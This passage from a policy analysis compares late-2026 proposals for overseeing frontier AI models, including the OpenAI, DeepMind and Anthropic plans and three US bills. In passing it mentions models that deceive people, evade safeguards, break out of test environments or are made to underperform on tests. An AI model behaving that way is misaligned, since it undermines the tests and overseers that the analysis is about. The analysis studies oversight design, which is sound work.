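Suppose the law allows 30 days for an evaluation, and CAISI has two teams that each need all of that time to evaluate one model. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two evaluations and the other three models go on sale without one. Unless CAISI can guess the risks before testing, the choice of which models to test won't depend on how dangerous they are. Developers might also learn to submit models at busy times. OpenAI's list of acceptable reasons for a missed deadline ends with "other constraints", so a statute would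 need to exclude delays that the developer caused, for instance by handing over the model late.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of models it must evaluate, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, one 30-day extension would let CAISI finish four of the five evaluations. A second would let it finish all five, though the last developer would have waited 90 days. Khan does not specify how long an extension should last or what should happen when it ends. If release then became automatic, an agency still could not block a model by doing nothing, and CAISI would have more time to publish a warning.

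Money would help CAISI more, and Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implies about $100 million a year for it, more than six times its 2026 funding. At that level, the main constraint would be hiring experts, because the companies can pay them far more. The lack of funding seems the easiest flaw in the blueprint to fix, and Congress could fix it without giving CAISI a veto.

In July, OpenAI came close to addressing the wider criticism, without mentioning Khan. Lehane wrote that CAISI could shift safety towards preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". CAISI could do that when developers follow its advice, but the blueprint still relies on accountability afterwards when they don't.

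### How OpenAI's position has moved

In the same July article, Lehane praised two plans that go further than OpenAI's own. He called the Great American AI Act draft, which includes licensed private verifiers, a productive step, and described proposals by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as thoughtful. This praise commits OpenAI to little, because Lehane's list of the essential elements of a federal law included government testing, audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblower protection, but no power to stop a release.

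OpenAI went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He also announced the company's support for California's two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed. Most importantly, he wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Governments would then share the job of judging risk, which the June blueprint left to the developer. But Lehane named no agency that could enforce such a bar. He also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, and he still presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law.

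Within a week, OpenAI had added two more commitments. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal framework but did not want to wait for one. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are under control, before any training run that it expects to raise capabilities significantly. This moves the check earlier than release, but the company still makes the decision.

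OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. It had already asked for yearly audits in the June blueprint, but now it was supporting a bill that would require audits. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

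By November OpenAI was talking about limits on AI itself. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that the company would propose "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, and press Congress harder to act. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted in Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

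OpenAI has been much clearer about wanting limits on the speed of AI development than about who would enforce them. It now accepts that governments should help decide when development should stop. It probably does not yet accept that an agency could order an unwilling developer to stop, a power it explicitly ruled out for CAISI in June.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants testing to be voluntary at first and later a condition of sale. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that its board would have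 a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

The body would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated benchmarks instead of by training computation, so the definition would change as models improve. This could tempt a developer to make a model score badly to avoid the rules, but Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country.

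At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass.

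Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This is prior approval, even though a private body would run the tests. It also reverses OpenAI's rule on delays, at least by default, because the model could not be released until it passed. Hassabis does not discuss what would happen if the body ran late.

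| | Who tests | Who judges the risk | Who can stop a release | Who reviews the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, as well as the developer | The developer, after CAISI's advice | Nobody outside the company | No order to review |
| Hassabis's voluntary stage | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer | Nobody outside the company | No order to review |
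| Hassabis's mandatory stage | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The standards body, by setting the pass mark | A failed test bars the model from the US market; enforcer not specified | Not specified |

The missing right of appeal is a serious gap, because a company that failed testing would lose access to the whole US market. FINRA offers a possible precedent, since brokers can appeal its disciplinary decisions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, but he did not say whether it could compel a company that refused.

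Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as converging on bodies that could limit access to models deemed too dangerous. In Altman's case, this refers to a separate idea, a US-led international forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules. The forum could withhold American technology from a country that broke the rules, but that is different from stopping an American developer from releasing a model at home.

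### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Other large developers have been less specific. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Hassabis's plan "important", according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also praised it. Both companies have testing agreements with CAISI, so they accept outside testing. Their general praise does not show whether they would accept the plan's mandatory stage, in which a failed test would keep a model off the market, or who they think should judge the risk.

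Meta's position is even less clear. It was not among the companies that signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and in July Axios had heard only that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing his own memo.

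## The view that an agency should be able to stop a release on an outside evaluator's findings

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June 2026, soon after OpenAI's blueprint. Both companies want developers to test their models, publish the results and let outsiders check them, but they disagree about what should happen when the results are bad. OpenAI would have the developer explain itself in public, while Anthropic would let a government agency fine the developer, hold back its next models or restrict the ones already in use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

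Anthropic recommends the disclosure and evaluation duties outright, but for the power to block a release it offers lawmakers a set of "possible approaches" to choose from. It says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

### Who is covered and what they publish

The framework would cover a developer that passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold and either the AI revenue test or the research spending test. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

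Each covered developer would publish a safety framework and name the executive accountable for it. The developer would certify to the agency each year that it had followed the framework, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

A new model would need a system card only if it were materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the company has already deployed, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A cheaper version of an existing model, with the same abilities and safeguards, would not need one.

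The six-monthly risk report would cover every model the company offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would describe the threats the company is tracking, how its models' abilities affect them, and how much risk remains after safeguards. Under Anthropic's standard for redactions, a member of the public should still be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk much as someone with all the company's information would.

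### What the evaluator receives and publishes

Each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions about safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe. Illinois auditors have no express right to access the models.

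The evaluator would then publish a review of the latest risk report. The evaluator would have to assess whether the report contains enough information, its analysis is rigorous, and its redactions are appropriate, and state any disagreement with its key claims, especially about the overall level of risk. Evaluators could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but they could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

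An evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, so it would need another source of money. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common industry fund, and possibly a cooling-off period for people who move between jobs. It also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. As one possibility, it suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because it stops the developer from choosing its own evaluator.

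### From a finding to an order

The agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
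4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks. It could also seek to bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already deployed.

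These remedies mostly take effect after a release. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish its review before a model goes on sale, and the system card is due at deployment. Suppose a company publishes its risk report in January and releases the model that can help with work on a pathogen in February. The next report is not due until July, so the evaluator's review of it could come five months or more after customers got access. An evaluator that already had access to the model might warn of the danger sooner, but the company would not have to wait for it. The agency's strongest preventive power is to hold back the developer's next model until the company fixes the problem with this one.

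### Two combinations of safeguards

Anthropic lists several safeguards against government overreach. The agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophic risk is imminent, the law could fast-track the lawsuit or allow a provisional order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The law could limit the agency's discretion to the four violations, so that it could not act on its own assessment of risk. It could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and ignore anything unrelated to their risks and evaluation record. Developers could also get expedited judicial review.

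Anthropic writes that these safeguards and the remedies "can be mixed and matched", and the choice makes a large difference. Here are two possible laws, both consistent with the framework:

| | Lighter law | Stronger law |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies | Fines and a ban on further models | Also limits on models already deployed |
| How a remedy takes effect | The agency sues and waits for judgment | The agency issues the order itself |
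| Imminent danger | Fast-tracked lawsuit | The order applies at once |
| Grounds | The four violations | The four violations |
| Developer's protection | The agency must persuade a judge first | Expedited review after the order |

Suppose an evaluator reports on 1 March that users can get past the pathogen model's safeguards in an afternoon, and calls the risk significant. Under the lighter law, the agency sues two weeks later and wins in September. The model stays on sale throughout, and winning only allows the agency to fine the company and hold back its next model. Under the stronger law, the agency orders the company in mid-March to limit access, and a court reviews the order by mid-May. The order prevents six months of exposure if the evaluator was right, but if the evaluator was wrong, the company loses two months of sales and customers lose a useful product for that time.

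A provisional order looks like the best compromise, because it takes effect quickly but cannot continue unless a judge agrees. The hard part is defining "imminent". A model with weak safeguards may be dangerous for a year without anyone knowing of a specific attack being prepared. If the agency had to show that an attack was close, it could rarely use the order.

Anthropic's announcement *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with an essay by the company's chief executive, says policymakers could begin with a lighter-touch approach. The plan Axios described as a power to block releases could therefore start as little more than a system of fines.

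### Power moves to whoever writes the evaluation

If Congress confined the agency to the four violations, officials could not stop a model out of dislike for the company or on the basis of their own theory of the risk. But much of the power would move to the evaluator. Suppose intelligence officials believe that a terrorist group is getting useful laboratory advice from a model, while the developer and its evaluator both rate the risk as low. The agency could not base an order on its own assessment.

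An agency that needed an outside evaluator's findings to stop a release could get around that requirement by deciding that the evaluator lacked time, access or qualifications. These grounds leave the agency much more discretion than they appear to. If it disliked a reassuring review, it could reject the evaluator, demand another, and hold back the company's next model in the meantime. Licensing evaluators in advance would limit this, since the agency would find it harder to call an evaluator unqualified after licensing it.

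The evaluator could not force the agency to act, however. Under the framework, the agency "may" pursue remedies, so it could take no action on an alarming review, although the equal-treatment rule would make it harder to do this for a favoured company. A stop would therefore need a finding from the evaluator or the developer, a willing agency and, if the company fought it, a judge who agreed. These conditions make a wrongful stop less likely, but they also make it more likely that a dangerous model is released.

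The agency can also act on a finding in the developer's own risk assessment, so a company that candidly described a significant risk would give the agency grounds to restrict its models. Companies would learn to avoid calling risks "significant", and the public would depend on the evaluator to object.

Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself. But if the agency that enforces the law also did the evaluations, allowing it to act only on an evaluator's findings would protect no one, because the findings would be its own. Congress could separate the roles by having CAISI evaluate models and another agency enforce the law.

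**When evaluators disagree.** The framework requires at least one evaluator but has no rule for conflicting findings. Suppose each evaluator wrongly flags 10% of safe models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a finding from either of two evaluators is enough to flag a model, they will flag 19% of safe models and miss 4% of dangerous ones. If both must agree, they will flag 1% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. In practice, evaluators who use the same tests will often make the same mistakes, so a second evaluator would help less than these figures suggest. A statute would still need a rule, because otherwise a developer with one alarming review could commission a reassuring one and argue that the evidence was mixed.

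If "significant" risk isn't defined by a number, two evaluators could also agree on the facts and disagree on whether a risk is significant. Both might put the chance of a model contributing to a catastrophe at 1% a year, but one might call that small and the other intolerable. If five developers each had a model with that level of risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year for each model, it would be about 5%.

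Nobody can measure these probabilities well, which is a good reason not to write a precise figure into law. But without any figure, private evaluators would decide how much risk the public should accept, and each might decide differently. Evaluators could at least publish a rough probability with their reasoning, so that an agency or court could see whether they disagreed about the model or about the meaning of "significant".

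### The comparison with aviation

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the thinking behind the framework in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same day. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

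Amodei did not always favour this. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but unclear what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could have missed the real dangers while burdening companies with pointless requirements. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy. When a list of requirements is rigid, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence. Amodei thinks that evidence came from the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company declined to release widely in April.

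The comparison with aviation is useful, but it makes Anthropic's framework sound stricter than it is. A new type of airliner needs the FAA's certificate before it can carry passengers. The framework has no such step, and more closely resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft that is already flying. Aviation also has a rough numerical standard for acceptable risk, since regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with decades of data on parts and accidents, whereas evaluators of frontier models have a few years of data on products that change every few months. Many users will also try to defeat the models' safeguards, a problem that is rare with pilots.

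Amodei treats the comparison with aeroplanes as temporary. He expects that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, look more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, which could justify more aggressive measures than the June proposal. He gives severe biological risk as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders there.

### What Amodei added in November

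By the end of November, Amodei wanted government to act well before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, though he still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
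- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. Government could block commercial releases, and also internal training and deployment, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- All frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning the kind with no human involvement.
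- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training and internal use fills a large gap in the June framework. The framework's risk reports would cover an especially risky model that a company kept internal, but the agency's remedies concerned deployment, and none was aimed at training.

The November essay is vaguer about when an agency could block a release. In place of the four violations, Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but does not describe it. An agency might again have to rely on an evaluator's finding, or it might judge "unacceptable risk" for itself, which the confined version of the June framework would forbid. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) doubts that any process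 can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports giving an agency the power to block releases, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

The speed limit would partly avoid this problem. Amodei suggests that when a company has a model with significantly greater capabilities, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The basic wait would apply whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous, so evaluators would not have to agree on what "significant risk" means. Someone would still have to decide which models had "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

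The wait would probably slow AI progress by months, not years. Lifland estimates that a wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model already available to them, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in his earlier essay of gaining "an extra year or two".

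Both estimates rely on the same group's modelling, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The estimates also measure only the delay. Sixty days would give evaluators time to examine a model before it began shaping its successors, which could matter more than the delay itself if they found a problem and the agency could extend the wait.

The fifth principle is the least developed. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that endorsing the idea was much easier than defending any particular mechanism. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research. A cap would be cruder, but an agency could enforce it without first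 deciding whether safety had improved enough.

Amodei also wants developers to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, and considers liability vital but not sufficient on its own. Mowshowitz is more critical of Amodei's belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

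### Whether Anthropic is writing rules for its own benefit

People will naturally suspect that a leading company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

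The suspicion extends beyond the White House. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was necessary but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

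Sacks's point about small custom models is weak against the June framework. A business that adapts a model for its own staff would be covered only if it met both the computation test and one of the financial tests, and very few do. His point about fixed costs is better, but it applies mainly to mid-sized developers just above the threshold, which are also the companies most likely to take business from Anthropic. If compliance cost $25 million a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earned $25 billion. Lowering the threshold would make this burden worse, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

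Anthropic would also have less to change than some rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, already covers how the company selects external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. A law requiring such reviews would extend to competitors a burden that Anthropic has already accepted. This would suit a company trying to handicap its rivals, but also one that thinks the reviews are necessary and does not want to be at a disadvantage for having them.

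In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had led to accusations of regulatory capture. His main reply, in the November essay, is that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects, and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. That is a strong argument for a law that binds everyone, including Anthropic, whose models would be among the first that an agency could restrict. It does less to justify letting Anthropic shape the details, especially the standards for evaluators. These matter most because, under the June framework, a developer that could influence who qualifies as an evaluator would also influence which models the agency could stop.

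## The view that release should need government approval or licensed verification

Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, and some members of Congress think developers should need outside consent before releasing a model. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Anthropic's June framework would require this. By December 2026 there were three federal bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, though only one clearly makes approval a condition of release.

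### Why check before launch

Voluntary testing works only while developers want to take part, and a company that expects a bad result is the most likely to withdraw. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts that most developers cooperate with CAISI, but points out that any of them can withdraw at any time, which the public would not tolerate in other dangerous industries.

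The memo's other main argument is that some harm is irreversible. If an agency wrongly holds a model back, it can correct the mistake a month later, but nobody can undo a biological attack. This argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes and weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch those off, as Anthropic did in June. Even then, a check before launch would prevent whatever harm users could do in the first few weeks.

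Sexton compares AI to cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which he believes the United States vets before they reach the public. Medicines and nuclear reactors do need approval in advance, but cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. The comparison therefore supports government standards more clearly than it supports requiring approval before release.

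Third Way also argues that a government veto already exists, but without rules. The June order against Anthropic followed another company's report of a way around one model's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation, and officials treated a comparable OpenAI model differently. The memo would bar any model that failed its review, which is a veto by any ordinary definition, although Sexton says the aim is not to give government a standing veto. The main change would be that everyone knew the procedure in advance.

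Members of Congress argue more simply that companies should not judge their own products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants developers to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), asked for government standards and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

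Third Way would accept either CAISI or licensed private verifiers as the gatekeeper. CAISI could use classified intelligence and its role would be easy to understand, but government agencies can be slow, and a White House could use its control over releases for reasons other than safety. Private verifiers might be quicker and harder for politicians to influence, but the developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Congress has done the most detailed work on private verifiers.

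### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act, which covered subjects from AI research to school teaching. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July the two introduced the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

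The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, each with all the duties of the one before:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. It must report on each new model and on critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
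- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organisation.

According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a think tank's comparison with the state laws, the June draft would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill removed that exemption for the basic duties, but the heavier duties still apply only to companies that meet both financial tests. A company that spent $15 billion on AI in three years and earned $1 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its models were. Officials could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them.

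The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the private verifiers. Each applicant would design its own tests and submit a plan describing them, along with its methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology and check that developers fix problems. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

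The verifier would work continuously, with access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would assess risks from internal use as well as from released models. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a bad report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

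The Illinois audit only checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, but a FRONTIER verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

**The standard.** The verifier would ask whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

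expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × cost of that catastrophe

Suppose a model that can help with work on a pathogen is worth $50 billion to society, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. If a verifier puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $20 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the model passes. At 5%, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 5% here, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite results.

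A worse problem with this standard is that the more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk its developer could leave in place. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the probability of harm from 1% to 0.1%, and the expected harm from $20 billion to $2 billion. The developer should obviously install it, but the model passes without it because its benefits already exceed its risks. A better standard would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

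### From a finding of danger to a court

Under the FRONTIER Act, a case can go from a verifier to a court in two ways, only one of which concerns danger. Under the other, the verifier may refer violations of the verification rules to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. These officials can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a judge to order the developer to comply. The violations are mostly procedural, such as refusing access or failing to file a response.

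The list does not include releasing a model that the verifier considers inadequately protected. A developer must describe what it is doing about the verifier's recommendations, but no clause plainly requires it to carry them out. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) found the same weakness in the June draft. Under that draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's advice. Bullock doubted that an agency could safely fill the gap by regulation, because courts have become sceptical of broad readings of agencies' powers.

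The July bill partly fixed this by adding emergency orders. If a verifier decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's release, internal use or development. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which matters because most developers covered by the Act would have no verifier.

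Here is how long a contested order could take. Suppose the verifier refers the pathogen model on 4 March.

1. On 6 March the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has until 16 March to ask for a hearing. The Commerce Department holds the hearing, shows the company the information it relied on, and has to demonstrate that adequate evidence supports the order.
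3. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, by 15 April.
4. The provisional order expires on 20 April at the latest. Before then the Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a fresh finding.
5. The company can now challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court must set a timetable within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

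A company could therefore lose access to its market for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the Act until there was a final order. Even then, the judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a test the government could meet more easily than proving the order was right. The attorney general could enforce an order through the same court, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

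The earlier difficulty with Anthropic's provisional order was defining "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but not an attack. A Secretary could then stop the pathogen model because its safeguards are weak today, without evidence that anyone is planning to use it. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court would have to decide whether to accept it.

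The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other kind of order issued on that ground. This provision responds directly to the improvised action against Anthropic, but it would work only if officials were candid about their reasons. A future administration could call its order an export control and justify it some other way.

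Sexton criticizes both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft for never requiring anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and the verifier's next regular assessment might be months away.

### What Trahan changed, and two stronger bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the July version would have displaced some stronger state laws, but the new one does not. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. The revision keeps private verifiers and still has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

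Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to make every company accept them.

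The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

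Unlike the other two bills, SAFE deals directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This is close to the "speed limit" in Amodei's November essay, but SAFE specifies which agency would impose the limit.

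The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The appeals entries for MONITOR and SAFE give the usual federal rule that a company can ask a court to review an agency's final decision unless Congress provides otherwise.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, assessed by a licensed private verifier if very large | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
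| Standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The conditions for federal approval | Safety standards set by government |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in | The federal government | The developer, within the standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| Does official silence allow release? | Yes | No, since release needs approval | Probably, once a model has passed its tests |
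| Internal deployment | Verifier assesses it; Secretary can suspend it | Approval rule applies to release | Tested beforehand |
| Appeal | Department hearing, then the courts | Usual court review | Usual court review; sponsors promise due process |
| Emergency power | Orders of up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Government can block dangerous models | Secretary can halt a model |
| Start | Emergency orders on enactment; verification at least a year after the first licence | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Emergency orders almost at once; most other rules after 18 months |
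| Sponsors | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) in July; Trahan leads the revision | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In early December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft that its sponsors had not formally introduced, and the MONITOR Act was days old. Any bill, including the FRONTIER Act, that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

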